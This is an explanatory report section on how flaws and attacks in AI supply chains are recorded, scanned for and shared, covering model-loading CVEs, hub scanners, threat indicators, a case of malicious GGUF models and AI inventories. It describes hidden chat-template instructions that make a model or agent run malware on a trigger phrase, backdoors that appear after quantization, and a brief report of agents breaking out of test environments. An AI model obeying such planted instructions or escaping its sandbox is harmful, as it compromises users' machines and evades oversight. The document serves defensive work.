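Avoiding pickle does not always solve the problem. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) examines Keras and Skops, a library for sharing models built with the scikit-learn toolkit. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a plain-text data format, but their loading software turns the descriptions back into working Python objects. The paper reports six ways to run an attacker's code while a model loads, all of which led to CVE records. Four exploit this rebuilding step, and the other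 two use older formats that still rely on pickle. These flaws suit the CVE system well because they are in frameworks with numbered versions. Keras 3.9, for example, fixed the first flaw by restricting which modules a model file could call on.

One of the six was harder to classify, because whether it was a flaw depended on what protection a Keras setting was meant to provide. The setting, called "safe mode", is supposed to block dangerous content, but Keras silently ignored it when loading an older file format. Google's security team first declined to treat this as a vulnerability, saying that it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary. The Keras developers then fixed the problem in version 3.11.3, and Google issued a CVE identifier.

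Ordinary pickle loading offers no protection against malicious code. A malicious pickle file uses the format as its designers intended, so the framework contains no mistake for a CVE record to describe. The shop would have to learn about this malicious artefact from the hub or a threat report. PyTorch has a restricted mode that accepts little more than weights from a pickle file, but the user must then get the code that defines the model separately, and that code could be malicious too.

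### Flaws in what a model does

A record of a prompt injection can be useful if it names an application. For example, CVE-2024-3303, as reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, concerns GitLab, a platform for storing and discussing code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The record lists three ranges of affected versions and the release that ends each range, so an administrator can see whether to update.

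A record against the model behind such a feature would be less useful. The same text may work on a competitor's model and fail on the original at the next attempt, so a tester can report only a success rate under stated settings, such as 30 in 100 tries. The shop can fix the problem better in its own code, by making the order look-up tool check which customer is logged in, so that the model never receives another customer's order, whatever instructions the message contains.

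Memorised data is harder to handle this way, because anyone can download an open-weight model and prompt it without going through the shop's chatbot. A repeatable test would have to include the prompt and the expected answer, so publishing it would spread the phone number further. Publishing a hash of the number would hardly help, because a computer can hash every possible phone number until one matches.

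A test that exposes a poisoned model is hard to find. An evaluator who does not know the trigger phrase could send thousands of ordinary questions and see nothing wrong. Once somebody discovers the phrase, it may work more reliably as a test than most prompt injections, because the attacker wanted it to work every time. Identifying the affected derivative models would still depend on whether their makers had named the parent model.

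### Whether a model should have a CVE record

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE record should nearly always name the software around a model rather than the model itself. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA compares a model to a database behind an insecure web form. If an attacker extracts data by sending crafted queries through the form, the database worked as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed the queries on.

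NVIDIA proposes two tests for any suggested record. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it, rather than an attack that works on models in general. NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no. It says deliberately backdoored weights "may warrant" a record because they are a particular file with a repeatable defect, though it often prefers to handle even these by checking where data and files came from.

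The argument works well for Keras and GitLab, where the record led users to a fixed version. It is weakest for memorised data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all the data it has memorised, with no application in between to restrict access. NVIDIA suggests differential privacy as one remedy, which limits how much any single record can influence a result. However, developers usually apply it during training, and a downstream company that has only the finished weights cannot repeat that training. The two tests also give an unclear result. All language models can memorise text, but one person's phone number in one set of weights is a very specific flaw. Whether the model has "failed" depends on whether repeating its training text counts as part of its intended task.

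The exception for poisoned models has a different problem, which is that it depends on intent. Careless data collection could teach a model the same harmful response to a phrase that deliberate poisoning would. The shop would need the same warning either way and might never find out whether anyone had meant to cause the behaviour.

NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in not having flaws recorded against them. But it also makes the software that those flaws would be recorded against instead. In *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran, Keller notes that flaws in NVIDIA's Triton inference server received ordinary CVE records and patches.

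The CVE Program's AI working group has moved slowly in a similar direction. In January 2025 the Program's board heard that the group was drafting a document to guide CNAs. By October the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products, covering flaws in model loading and prompt injection. According to the Program's minutes, the group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves. The Program does not appear to have published a final version, so CNAs still have to decide difficult cases without it.

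According to Keller, one of the group's early conclusions is that a prompt injection that only gets past a filter would generally not qualify for a CVE record, but one that exposes personal data or reveals hidden functions could. This test depends on the result of the attack, while NVIDIA's depends mainly on where the fault lies. The group's test would include the attack on the shop's order tool but exclude a message that makes the chatbot swear. Read broadly, it might also cover memorised phone numbers and backdoors, although Keller says that poisoned models typically receive no CVE identifier today.

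Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also says that poisoning and similar attacks fall outside existing catalogues such as CVE, but treats this as a gap to close. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a separate system for reporting flaws in machine-learning models, including those that are not security vulnerabilities. It would be a counterpart to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher tells the supplier first and allows time for a fix before going public.

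*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and centres that pass reports to everyone concerned. Such centres would help because a failure in one model may carry over to others, and several organisations may have to act. Recipients would subscribe to tags, so Meta might follow "Llama 3.3" and a government agency might follow "Impacts: Cybersecurity". *FLARE-AI* (2026) compares existing systems for reporting AI flaws, describes them as fragmented, and presents another intended to improve coordination between them.

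A separate system could accept all four of the shop's flaws. It would add little for the Keras flaws, which the CVE system already handles. It would help most with memorised data, because a researcher could send the phone number privately to the model's publisher while subscribers received only a general warning. It could also alert many model makers to a prompt injection that works on all their products. For a poisoned model, a tag is too broad to identify the affected file, and the warning would reach the makers of derived models only if they followed the parent's tag. The system could also receive invented reports, like those about SQLite, and these would be harder to check, because testing a claim that a model fails 3% of the time takes more work than looking for a line of code that does not exist.

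It is probably best to handle flaws differently depending on their type. Flaws in frameworks and applications should have CVE records, while poisoned weights need a public record that identifies the exact file by its hash, whether or not the record's identifier begins with "CVE". Memorised data should be reported privately to the publisher. None of the proposals provides the missing list of derivatives.

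### AVID and the CWE list

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, already accepts flaws that fall outside the CVE system. Contributors can submit an AI vulnerability and attach reports of concrete cases. Each vulnerability gets an identifier and a short description. AVID classifies risks by their effect (security, ethics or performance) and by six stages of development, from understanding the business problem to deployment.

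It has few entries. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities on its public site (13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023) and ten reports (two from 2025). By comparison, the CVE list now gains several hundred records a day.

One of the 2025 reports concerns a small model on Hugging Face that rates text as positive or negative. It gives biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]". Anyone can repeat this test in a minute, and many AI flaw reports offer no test that easy. The entry names the model and links to its page. As Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce it, however, it gives no remedy and no commit, hash or list of derived models, so a scanner could not use it to identify which copies of the model to flag. Someone had pointed out the bias on Twitter in March 2022, and the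 model's page already listed it, so a developer who read that page would have learned nothing new from AVID.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the catalogue of weakness types that CVE records draw on, and it has over 900 entries. According to Cisco, which helps lead the CWE group on AI, the July 2024 release added CWE-1426, which covers software that does not properly check the output of an AI model. The same release revised CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that cannot cope with inputs altered to deceive them.

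Prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427, which the GitLab record cites. Guidance reproduced by CIRCL limits the use of CWE-1427 to cases where the software failed to neutralise input while building a prompt. A different type may fit better if the main mistake was to trust a third-party source, or if someone used prompts to get around the model's restrictions (jailbreaking). This precision helps developers because each mistake needs a different correction. But a CWE entry describes a general kind of weakness, so the shop cannot learn from it whether its own model has that weakness.

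Counting the CVE records that concern AI is also hard. The CVE Program's working groups planned tags for AI-related records (CVE Program, 2025). In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used several AI agents to sort the records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain, and those about attacks on models. Keller advises organisations to keep their own list of AI weaknesses, including those without a CVE identifier, until there is an agreed registry. The shop's list might contain the file hash of its model, the prompts that caused trouble and the date of each test.

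### What a hub scanner inspects

For most people who download a model, the nearest thing to a vulnerability record is the label beside the file. Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues studied, only Hugging Face documented scans of uploaded models. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, checks every file, and another scan looks for passwords and keys uploaded by accident. Picklescan lists the modules and functions that a pickle file would import. Services from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog look for patterns associated with known attacks on model files. Hugging Face displays the most severe result as the overall label.

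These scans can show that a file would call a suspicious function when loaded, but they do not test the model's answers. A "Safe" label on the shop's model is therefore no evidence about whether the model has memorised phone numbers, is vulnerable to prompt injection or responds to a trigger phrase. If the weights are in Safetensors format, the label also adds little information about code, because the format leaves almost no room for any.

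The name of a function is weak evidence of an attack, even in a pickle file. Python's `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, is useful to attackers, but many legitimate object-detection models also need it to load. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories and found no malicious behaviour. Most were object-detection models that used `getattr`. Hugging Face had labelled another 2,998 files "caution" and 5,840 "safe", and 685 pickle-based files had no valid result.

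### How often scanners are wrong

Qin and colleagues ran three widely used scanners on the 685 files without a valid result, the 21 "unsafe" files and nine demonstration attacks. The false-alarm rates below are shares of the harmless files that each scanner could process.

| Scanner | Basis for its decision | Files processed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 69.8% | 4.2% |
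| PickleScan | Lists of dangerous and permitted functions | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Short list of permitted functions | 98.3% | 99.6% |

ModelScan had a low false-alarm rate, but this is less impressive because it failed to process nearly a third of the files. Fickling rejected almost everything at its default settings. The sample included files chosen because Hugging Face had flagged them or had no result for them, so the rates may differ for ordinary downloads.

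The demonstration attacks also showed that a scanner and a machine-learning framework may read the same file differently, so the framework can run instructions that the scanner never examined. None of the three scanners could process the seven examples of this kind. ModelScan finished scanning the other two attacks but reported nothing wrong, which is worse for a user than an error message.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38% of 13,466 files saved with unsafe methods, mainly because it recognised only pickle and its variants. The rest were in formats that an attacker could exploit, so 62% is not the share of real attacks that the scanner missed.

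Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners on Hugging Face, with the company's permission, by uploading 11 files, seven of which opened a command shell when loaded. The flaws behind these attacks had been public for several weeks. The scanners labelled four of the seven "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never returned a result for the other. They also labelled two of the four harmless files "Unsafe", because those files contained a type of layer that can hold code but in this case did nothing.

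The commercial scanners disagreed. Protect AI caught an attack based on the first Keras flaw, while JFrog reported no issue. JFrog flagged a different malicious Keras file that Protect AI missed. Showing the most severe result helped in both cases, but it also passed on JFrog's false alarms. Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, and the companies may have improved their scanners since.

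DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, examines how a file would use each function. It follows the framework's normal loading process but records risky steps instead of running them. It discards routine steps, and a language model then assesses whether the rest look like a legitimate way to rebuild a model. In testing, DITTO detected all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones.

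This is a large improvement, though the collection includes the nine attacks that had already defeated or confused the older scanners. At the same rate, DITTO would wrongly flag about 67 of the 9,544 pickle-based files in popular repositories. Real attacks seem to be rare among popular files, so most of its alarms there could be false. However, a small security team could review 67 files by hand. An attacker might also try to influence the language model through text in the file, which would be another prompt injection.

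The labels matter because people rely on them. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed a non-representative sample of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. That confidence would have been misplaced for the two malicious files labelled "Safe". Both were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, so they should have been labelled "not checked".

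## Threat reports, indicators and information sharing

In late November 2026, Malspark, a security research project, found five malicious models on Hugging Face that none of the hub's scanners had flagged. The models had no CVE record because no legitimate product contained a flaw to record. Users learned of them from a threat report by Düzgün (2026), *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

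A threat report, unlike a vulnerability record, describes an attack. It covers how the attack works, what traces it leaves and, if known, who is behind it. These traces are called indicators of compromise, such as the hash of a malicious file, a network address that malware contacts or a folder that it creates.

Threat indicators go out of date faster than information about vulnerabilities. LiteLLM versions before 1.83.9 will always have the flaws that Check Point found, but an attacker can abandon an address or alter a file as soon as defenders start looking for it. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that used at least 3,501 Hugging Face demo pages to lead Roblox players to password-stealing malware. On 29 and 30 November the attackers created more than 1,500 repositories in 11 hours. JFrog, which uncovered the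 campaign, thinks they expected each batch to survive for a couple of days and had the next one ready by then. A company that blocked the addresses a week later would mostly have blocked pages that no longer existed.

File hashes can go out of date even faster. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a campaign that made over 6,000 commits in less than a month, and TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) mentions thousands of variants of the malware. After the first repository was taken down, another appeared with a new name and icons but the same malicious code. A search for features of that code could have found both. According to The Hacker News, analysts of the fake OpenAI model similarly traced six more repositories through a loader program that the repositories shared.

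Old indicators are still useful for checking past exposure. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports two malicious models that apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months. Anyone who downloaded one may still have it, so its hash is worth searching for. Network addresses are less reliable because they can be reassigned to innocent users. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a threat-intelligence service's records for four addresses linked to malicious models. The service last recorded an attack from one in December 2019 and from another in October 2022, and it recorded none from the other two.

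### Indicators along the supply chain

Krawczyk and colleagues propose that AI needs its own indicators, such as suspicious weights, unusual patterns in a dataset and modified training scripts. They do not assign these to stages of the supply chain, and they leave defining and testing them to future research. The table combines their suggestions with traces from real cases, and its last column is a judgement.

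| Stage | Traces to search for | How soon they go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Hash of a known poisoned file; the account that uploaded it; an odd phrase that recurs with the same answer | Hash and account quickly, phrase more slowly |
| Training | A script that differs from the reviewed copy; an unexpected outgoing connection | Slowly, because the comparison is with the organisation's own records |
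| Model distribution | Repository name and commit; file hash; altered instructions in the file; data beyond the end of the weights | Names within days, features of the file slowly |
| Libraries | Package name and version; file hash | Exact for one malicious release, useless for the next |
| Serving and use | Network addresses; files and processes that malware creates; known trigger phrases | Addresses within hours or days, the rest more slowly |

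The indicators that last longest are also the hardest to use. A computer can easily search for a hash, and a match is almost certainly correct. But someone looking for "unusual patterns in a dataset" has to decide what is usual, and the shop's support conversations probably contain many harmless phrases that recur with the same answer, such as questions about refunds.

The paper fully lists indicators of malicious model files only for the two models in the Help Net Security article, giving four file hashes and one network address. Krawczyk and colleagues consider such collections of indicators reliable for some cases but very limited in coverage.

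### Comparing a new file with known bad ones

An exact hash changes if even one byte of the file changes. Converting a model from pickle to Safetensors rearranges the bytes, so the hash changes even though every weight stays the same. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, also changes the weights. With a step of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.317 is stored as 3 steps and read back as 0.3. Publishers often offer the same model at several levels of quantization, each with its own hash. If the original contains a backdoor, the quantized versions may well contain it too, but a search for the original's hash won't find them.

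Approximate matching is meant to recognise changed files. Fuzzy hashing, which security companies already use on ordinary malware, summarises parts of a file so that similar files get similar summaries. TLSH, one such method, produces a short digest of each file and a score for how close two digests are. Fuzzy hashing should work well if an attacker has edited a few lines of text in a model file and left the weights alone, but badly after quantization, which changes bytes throughout the file.

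Deep hashing compares features of the model instead of raw bytes. A program extracts features such as the weights, the pattern of the layers or a fingerprint of the tokenizer (the part that splits text into pieces for the model). A neural network turns these features into a short binary code, and similar models should get similar codes. The distance between two codes is the number of positions at which they differ. In a simplified example, a known malicious model has the code 10110010 and a new file has 10100011. The codes differ at the fourth and eighth positions, so the distance is 2. An organisation that investigates any file at a distance of 2 or less would investigate this one.

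A higher limit catches more altered copies but also wrongly flags more innocent files. If a matcher wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public models, reviewers would face about 3,270 false alarms, whereas Malspark's search of the same collection found five malicious models. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest combining exact searches with several similarity scores. But their paper is a review, and the results it cites come from other kinds of data, so it does not show how well any of these methods works on models.

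A more basic difficulty is that most malicious models are likely to be copies of legitimate ones. The trojan in Malspark's report is 11.47 MB, which would be about 0.2% of a five-gigabyte model file, so a similarity score would place the infected file very close to the clean original. The score would be accurate, since the weights may be identical, but it would not reveal the trojan. Approximate matching is better suited to finding models related to one already known to be bad, including the unlisted derivatives described in earlier sections.

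Quantization can also introduce malicious behavior that the original model doesn't show. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack on GGUF, the file format used by popular programs for running models locally. Quantization rounds every weight, and the attacker exploits the rounding error to train a model that looks benign at full precision but becomes malicious once someone quantizes it. A quantized model can therefore be malicious even if it closely matches an original that appeared harmless in testing.

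### The malicious GGUF models of November 2026

A GGUF file contains, in order, a header, descriptive data, a table of the position and size of each block of weights, and the weights. The descriptive data usually includes a chat template, a small program that assembles the conversation into the text the model reads. The template can add instructions that the user never sees.

Düzgün scanned all public model repositories on 26 November. The five malicious models belonged to two accounts, and nobody has tied either account to a known group. An account called Mir2k had published two "uncensored" models with a Windows trojan placed after the last weights, in a part of the file that programs loading the model never read. The models' templates told them to begin each answer with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it. The other three models, from an account called timdedid, contained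 no trojan. When a message contained a common phrase, their template told any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Loading the files did not run any code, as the GGUF format intends, so the attackers relied on the user or the agent to run it. Safetensors would have blocked the appended trojan, because its loader rejects files with unexplained extra data, but Safetensors models use the same kind of chat template in a separate file. The shop could therefore record the correct hash of its weights and still miss an altered template. It needs to record the commit, which covers every file in the repository.

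The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The report's title calls these "victims", although its text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. 黃's Hong Kong news article, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, gives a total of 2,807 downloads when Hugging Face took the models down on 29 November.

The same article wrongly states that Mir2k's files were completely clean at first, which could lead someone to trust an infected early download. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the trojan was there from the start, although Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and did not replace these until the 26th. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) adds that the account changed each template twice that day. Each model must therefore have had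 at least three versions with different hashes, and a search for only the latest hash would miss the earlier ones.

An organisation could search for the following:

- **Names.** The accounts Mir2k and timdedid in download logs, model caches and internal registries. Names are quick to check but miss renamed files.
- **File hashes.** Malspark published these with its report.
- **Extra data.** A program can add the start of the weights section to the end of the farthest block and compare the result with the file's length. If the section starts at byte 6,000,000 and the farthest block ends 5,000,000,000 bytes later, the file should be about 5,006,000,000 bytes long. A length of 5,017,470,000 leaves 11.47 MB unexplained.
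- **The template.** An engineer can compare it with the one in the original publisher's repository, since it is ordinary text.
- **Traces on Windows computers.** For Mir2k these include a folder named `ollie` in the user's application data and a file named `d.exe` in the temporary folder. For timdedid, there may be a file named `payload.ps1` in the Windows temporary folder.
- **Agent logs.** Any command that downloaded a script and ran it in a hidden window deserves attention, whichever model was involved.

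The search for extra data is the most durable of these, because it would also find a different program from a different account. Malspark's four published detection rules and its free scanner, gguf-radar, automate parts of the work. Cornelißen advises reading the scanner's code and running it in isolation, since its repository was only two days old. The same precautions are sensible for any new component, including one that a defender installs in a hurry.

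Exact hashes also helped in this case. The three timdedid models were identical byte for byte. On 29 November Cornelißen requested the description of a similarly named model from the online library of Ollama, a program for running models. The hash in the description matched, which identified the model as a fourth copy without anyone downloading the file. That copy had 173 downloads. Hugging Face had already disabled its copies.

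The shop's server probably does not run Windows, so the trojan could not have run there, but a developer who tried one of the models on a laptop might have exposed the shop's credentials. ThreatRoundup tells readers to delete any matching models, while Cornelißen tells companies to stop using a matching file but keep it until someone has decided whether they need it as evidence. Keeping it is better for an organisation that may have to work out what the attacker took. Cornelißen also recommends disconnecting the computer and warns against ending the trojan's process, because this crashes Windows. The trojan may have run even if a search finds no traces of it.

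There were earlier signs. Mir2k was a new account and had created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected soon, such as "Qwen4-27B". Cornelißen also notes that Hugging Face's documentation limits its virus scan to files under 2 GB, which excludes many language models.

### Catalogues and feeds

Most organisations don't write their own threat reports, so they depend on collections that others maintain. The best known for AI is MITRE's ATLAS, which describes attackers' goals (tactics), the methods they use (techniques), defensive measures and case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 release. Additions that year, listed in MITRE's *Updates* (2025), include stealing credentials from an agent's configuration and prompt injection that waits for a trigger.

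ATLAS is incomplete. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds gaps in its coverage of harmful content, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and the coordination of agents, and notes that it relies on already documented attacks. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists eight threats from the AI Incident Database that ATLAS lacked. Some of this criticism is out of date. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 new case studies from a research phase that ended with the April 2026 update, though the project continues. Coverage of agents grew, and ATLAS now has monthly releases and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones.

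Software can read ATLAS easily. MITRE publishes all of it in one structured file, and it is also available in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information. CIRCL has a version for MISP, an open-source platform for sharing indicators. But an ATLAS technique describes a method, so a program cannot search a server for it as it would for a hash. An engineer at the shop could use the entry on triggered prompt injection to decide what to log, but would still need Malspark's report to know which files to look for.

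The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, records harm and near-harm involving AI systems. Its cases include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match. As of March 2026, it held 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. Nearly every entry has a title, description, date, alleged deployer, harmed party and implicated system. Contributors fill in the optional fields, such as the type of failure or the attacker's intent, much less consistently.

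These records help an organisation understand what can go wrong and which suppliers have had trouble. A program can download them, but they are far less useful for an automated search because the standard fields include no file hash or exact version. Krawczyk and colleagues still rate the database and ATLAS as the most mature and reliable sources they reviewed.

Malicious-package feeds are the easiest to use automatically. The Open Source Security Foundation's collection, for example, uses the same format as the OSV vulnerability database and identifies each malicious package by registry, name and version. A scanner that already reads OSV data can check the shop's libraries against it, and an entry for LiteLLM 1.107.0 would match that release exactly. Registries usually remove a malicious release soon after discovery, so the feed mainly helps organisations find malicious releases they have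 already installed. The collection covers software packages, and no feed of comparable reach appears to exist for models and datasets.

### Sharing in the United States

In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents and vulnerabilities. It is for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between CISA, companies and other governments. The playbook, which is entirely voluntary, sets out how partners can report, what legal protections apply and what CISA does with the information.

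A dedicated centre has made less progress. The White House's AI plan of summer 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security and modelled on existing centres for sectors such as finance, water and healthcare. By February 2026 the proposal was still a memo awaiting a decision, and CISA's Nick Andersen knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups. The centre does not appear to have opened since.

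The government moved faster on vulnerabilities. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, called for a clearinghouse for software flaws discovered by AI, which is now named Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as its managers. Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, the platform that CISA already used to coordinate disclosure with suppliers. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes Gold Eagle as an addition to existing channels, not a replacement. It should help with the duplicates and overload that worried speakers at the CVE Program's July forum. It would have been little use against Mir2k, because the models involved had no flaw to patch and no supplier to notify.

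Taking part in Gold Eagle is also voluntary, and Mondaq advises companies to consider how the program will handle liability and confidentiality. The main legal protection for sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits over threat indicators they share under its rules. It also allows defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping law. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The shop would therefore need to check a malicious prompt for customers' names and order details before passing it on.

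That law is due to expire in December 2026, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA (*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). If it lapses, companies could still share information, but their lawyers would have more reason to delay doing so. On 12 November the White House's AI task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. CISA has long worked with those operators but is not part of the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the group could struggle without CISA.

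A weakness of voluntary reporting is that companies choose when to disclose incidents. CNA notes that after a series of incidents in which agents broke out of their test environments, AI companies often disclosed them weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, makes some reporting compulsory from 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other rules apply. These duties apply to manufacturers, wherever they are based, of hardware and software sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU, and they cover products already on the market.

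A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that someone is actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the vulnerability or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available, and the final report on an incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and ENISA. The manufacturer must also tell affected users what has happened and what they can do to protect themselves.

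This last duty matters most to a downstream organisation. An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. A compromised release like LiteLLM's in October would therefore qualify if the company supplies the software commercially in the EU. The permission flaw that Check Point found would have to be reported only if there was reliable evidence that an attacker had used it.

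Much of the AI supply chain falls outside these duties. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter obligations, which on a plain reading of the Act begin only in December 2027. It is uncertain whether a file of model weights is a product in its own right, because the Act defines software as computer code. A commercial product that contains the model is more clearly covered.

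Running a chatbot on its own website does not by itself make the shop a manufacturer. If an attack exposes its customers' personal data, the shop may have a separate duty under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to notify the data protection authority. It would generally have to do so within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

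## Inventories of AI components

After the news that LiteLLM 1.107.0 contained malware, organisations that used the library had to find out whether they had installed that version. An organisation with an inventory can search it for `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.107.0` and get a list of affected systems. Otherwise, someone has to ask each team and list the packages on each server. That person will probably find a LiteLLM gateway, because engineers chose it, but could easily miss a copy that another library installed.

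### Looking up a library

An SBOM records which parts of a product require which other parts. Suppose the shop also has a tool that summarises product reviews. The tool uses an agent library that requires LiteLLM, so nobody at the shop chose LiteLLM for it. The shop can search its SBOMs for LiteLLM, then follow the recorded links to the agent library and on to the review tool to find out which program to stop.

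The current international baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA published on 29 July 2026 with partner agencies from Europe, Asia and elsewhere. It has 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and links to other components. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, such as who made it, when and with which tool.

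The 2021 version called for only top-level dependencies, while the new one calls for dependencies at every level. The change matters because recipients should be able to treat a component's absence from the list as evidence that a flaw in it does not affect them. In the reference stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, projects directly named fewer than half of the packages, so searching an SBOM that listed only those could easily have given false reassurance.

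Old inventories are worth keeping. If the shop had built a container during the two and a half hours when LiteLLM's malicious March versions were available, and rebuilt it the next day, the current SBOM would not list the malicious version, but the attacker would still have the stolen credentials. CISA expects a new SBOM for every release, so an organisation that keeps them all can look up what it was running on a given day.

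A match shows only that the component is present. Its supplier may still explain in a VEX statement that the flaw does not affect the product.

### What an AIBOM adds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) can meet CISA's baseline and still omit the parts that most affect a chatbot's answers. The baseline lets an SBOM leave out non-code files, which could include model weights and datasets. The baseline applies to AI software but adds no fields specific to it.

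An AIBOM fills this gap by also recording the exact model, the base model it came from, its datasets and adapters, the prompts, the external services and the system's security properties. Two formats exist for exchanging this information. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has an AI profile for models and a Dataset profile for data. The equivalent in CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, is called an ML-BOM.

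The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance in May on what an inventory of AI components should contain, whatever its format. The guidance lists 50 elements in seven groups: the inventory itself, the system, its models, its datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) explains that these elements supplement an ordinary SBOM and do not replace it.

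| Information | SPDX | CycloneDX | G7 guidance | CISA baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Package version | Package URL with commit | Identifier, version, date and hash | Same fields as any component |
| Base model | Lineage | Pedigree | Part of a general description | No AI-specific field |
| Datasets | Separate Dataset profile | Data components | Ten elements, including hash and provenance | No AI-specific field |
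| Prompts | No dedicated field | Prompt templates | No dedicated element | No AI-specific field |
| External services | Added in draft version 3.1 | Service entries | Listed under data flow | Covers hosted software, with open questions |
| Security properties | Limitations and standards met | Limitations and guardrails | Controls, certifications and links to known flaws | Left to separate advisories |

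OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* gives the most practical instructions for identifying a model. Its example entry for Qwen-7B uses a commit as the version number and names Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face as the supplier. Recording the supplier separately from the manufacturer would have helped after July's break-in at Hugging Face, because a search by supplier would have found every model that came through the hub, whoever made it. The guide also gives each quantized file its own entry, since a backdoor may appear in only one of them.

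A record can meet a format's rules and still contain little information. The SPDX AI profile has two conformance rules, both about licences. Each model must have one declared licence and one that the record's author has concluded applies. Neither rule requires the record to identify a base model or training dataset. Under the G7 guidance, records should include a model's lineage, but in the same element as its capabilities and known limitations. If suppliers write that element as a paragraph of text, it will be hard to search automatically.

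Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, criticise the G7 list on similar grounds. They argue that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. Their proposal gives model lineage a separate field but leaves a model's role, such as whether it is an adapter, for later because the vocabulary for it is less settled.

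### The shop's inventory

A short inventory of the example system might look like this. The model and dataset names are invented.

| Component | Identity | Links and other fields | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.106.2` | File hash; part of the gateway container | Library version |
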